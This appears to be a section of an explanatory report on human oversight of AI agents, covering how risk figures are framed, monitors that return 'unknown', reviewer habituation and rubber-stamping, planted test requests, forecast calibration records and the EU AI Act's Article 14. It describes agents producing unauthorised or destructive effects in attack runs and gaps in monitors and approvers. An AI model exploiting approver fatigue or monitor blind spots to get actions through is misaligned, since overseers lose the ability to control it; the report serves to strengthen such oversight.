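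Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues followed this up with 226 clinical psychologists in *Communicating violence risk* (2002). Stating the risk as a frequency made their decisions more cautious, and so did describing the violence vividly, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. Neither change added evidence about the patient. Replacing "2%" with "20 out of 1,000" in a company's approval prompts may therefore have much the same effect as quietly lowering its threshold.

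The format also affects the people who make the estimates. Slovic and colleagues found that clinicians gave lower probabilities when the answer scale had finer divisions at its low end. If two analysts use different scales, their forecasts may differ because of the scales.

Evidence on showing an AI's confidence is mixed. In one of the ordinary designs in the meal experiment, participants also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and they did no better than with the explanation alone. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing people a confidence score helped them match their trust to the model's reliability. That should help an approver, but it doesn't guarantee a better decision.

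None of these trials showed people a range, such as "between 0.5% and 8%". A range would at least show an approver that the evidence is limited, although people tend to make their ranges too narrow.

Sometimes the best answer is that nobody can tell yet. Suppose an agent wants to delete a table from a database that is probably a test copy. The chance of serious harm is 0.1% if it is a copy and 90% if customers are using it. If there is a 2% chance that customers are using it, the overall risk is

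**0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 90% = 1.9%**

Almost all of the estimated 1.9% risk of harm comes from uncertainty about whether the database is live, which someone could check. An approver who reads "1.9%" may approve the action without checking, but one who reads "unknown, because this database may be live" knows what to check.

The monitoring software in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* returns "unknown" when its records of an action's history are incomplete. In one test, it automatically blocked both violations and unknowns. Two agents each made 120 runs containing an attack, and the number of runs with unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. But when part of the record was missing, blocking unknowns meant that only 77% of legitimate tasks were completed. The paper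 therefore suggests sending unknowns to a person with an account of what is missing, but it didn't test how people would handle them.

### Finding out whether approvers still look

A company may require human approval for every important action without anyone examining the actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks classify agents by how people respond to their approval requests. Under this proposal, a bank may describe an agent as needing approval only if its logs show that people take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the logs show that people accept proposals reflexively, the bank must classify the agent as more autonomous, whatever its settings require.

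Such logs are easy to misread. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between an agent submitting its code and the reviewer responding rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The code probably spent longer waiting in a queue, but a manager who looked only at response times might conclude that reviewers had become much more careful.

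Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust does. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest, and reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the researchers had no measure of code quality, and better code from the agents would also have led reviewers to approve more and comment less.

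The wording of comments can't reliably show whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping either. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) started from the idea that lazier comments would give early warning of rubber-stamping, but half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, too few for ordinary measures of vocabulary to reveal much. People who approve an agent's commands usually write no comment.

Planted requests avoid these problems because the right answer is known in advance. Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank occasionally insert a clearly wrong proposal, record whether the approver catches it, and block it before it has any effect. Anthropic used a similar method on its hired testers, with a dangerous command that never ran, which shows that the method can measure attention in a test environment. Hsu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the results predict how approvers respond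 to unusual cases in real work.

One person's results will be imprecise. If an approver catches 15 of 20 planted requests in a month, the catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. A company would do better to pool results across a team than to rank individuals each month. Hsu and colleagues also call for labour protections and safeguards against using such tests to punish people. The company also has to count refusals of ordinary requests, since someone who refuses everything will catch every planted request.

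The choice of planted requests matters as much as their number. A command to wipe a server tests only whether the approver is paying attention, not whether they would notice that the agent is about to delete a colleague's files along with their own. Claude Code's classifier often misses this kind of action.

Until a company has run such tests, it should be wary of turning frequent approvals into standing permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that stops prompting the user about a command after 50 approvals may be relying on approvals the user gave without really deciding.

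### Recording forecasts and outcomes

None of these safeguards shows whether the forecasts are calibrated. Checking calibration requires a record of forecasts and outcomes, and someone other than the proposer should make the forecasts.

The monitor in the approval study works from recorded actions and, like auto mode's classifier, never reads the agent's own account of them. The study didn't compare its monitor with one that read the account, so its results don't measure how much this separation helps. They do show that a separate estimator needs the user's instructions. Without them, the monitor caught 30 rather than 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases.

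Hsu and colleagues describe a coding agent that works on a bank's internal software. It may read code, run tests and propose changes, but a person must approve each change before it becomes part of the software. A minimal record for one proposal, with invented details, might look like this.

| When | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The exact action and the agent's version | Remove an unused column from the orders table; version 14 |
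| | The estimator and its evidence | A separate model that saw the code and the request |
| | The forecast and its main assumption | 2% chance of lost data or an outage, if no other program uses the column |
| | Earlier attempts | Two, with forecasts of 9% and 6% |
| | The approver's own estimate, made first | 5% |
| At the decision | The decision and the reason | Approved after a backup, because the column slows down payments |
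| 30 days later | The outcome and how somebody checked it | No harm found in the error logs or by the payments team |

The line for earlier attempts alerts the approver to the optimizer's curse, so in this case they might ask for a fresh estimate of the third version.

If people approve 400 of this agent's changes a month, someone who hasn't seen the forecasts could pick ten of them at random each week and look for unreported harm. If they find two unreported problems among the 40 changes they check in a month, there are probably about 20 among all 400, and the forecasts look better in the ordinary record than they are. Engineers could also run a few refused changes on a copy of the system to find out whether the refusals were necessary.

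At the end of each month, the bank would group changes into bands by forecast and compare the forecasts in each band with the outcomes. If 200 changes had forecasts averaging 2%, about four should have done harm. Ten would be very unlikely if the forecasts were accurate, and the bank should then raise the forecasts in that band or lower the threshold until it finds the cause. It would review the planted requests at the same time. Hsu and colleagues let the claim that their example agent is reliable expire after one month, or sooner if the model, its tools or its controls change materially.

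This expiry rule conflicts with the need for a long record. By the 3/n formula, 400 changes without harm support only the claim that the risk is below 0.75%. Supporting a claim that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000 changes, or seven and a half months with the same agent, and few companies will go that long without updating a model. The bank can pool records from similar versions if it has reason to think they behave alike. Otherwise it has to accept the weaker claim and keep backups in case a change causes harm.

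### What the EU's AI Act requires

European Union law addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must enable the people who oversee them "to remain aware" of this tendency, to interpret the output correctly, to disregard or reverse it, and to stop the system. These duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the article doesn't mention harm estimates, planted requests or any minimum catch rate.

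Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The provider must make people aware of the bias, but over-reliance also depends on conditions at the organisation that uses the system. That organisation has a separate duty, under Article 26(2), to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. If it gives one employee 500 approvals a day, even a good warning from the provider may not help that employee much.

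Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving over-reliance requires knowing the right decision, which is often unknown. Planted requests could supply part of that proof by showing a regulator how often overseers accept an output that everyone agrees is wrong, but they would not show whether a particular real decision was biased.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. A second person adds little protection if both are inattentive. Two independent approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would still both approve about 75% of dangerous commands.

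None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to the institute's *Article 113* page, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the National Law Review lists as including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. A coding agent that proposes changes to ordinary software would probably fall into neither group, so the company that uses it will decide whether anyone checks the people who approve its changes.
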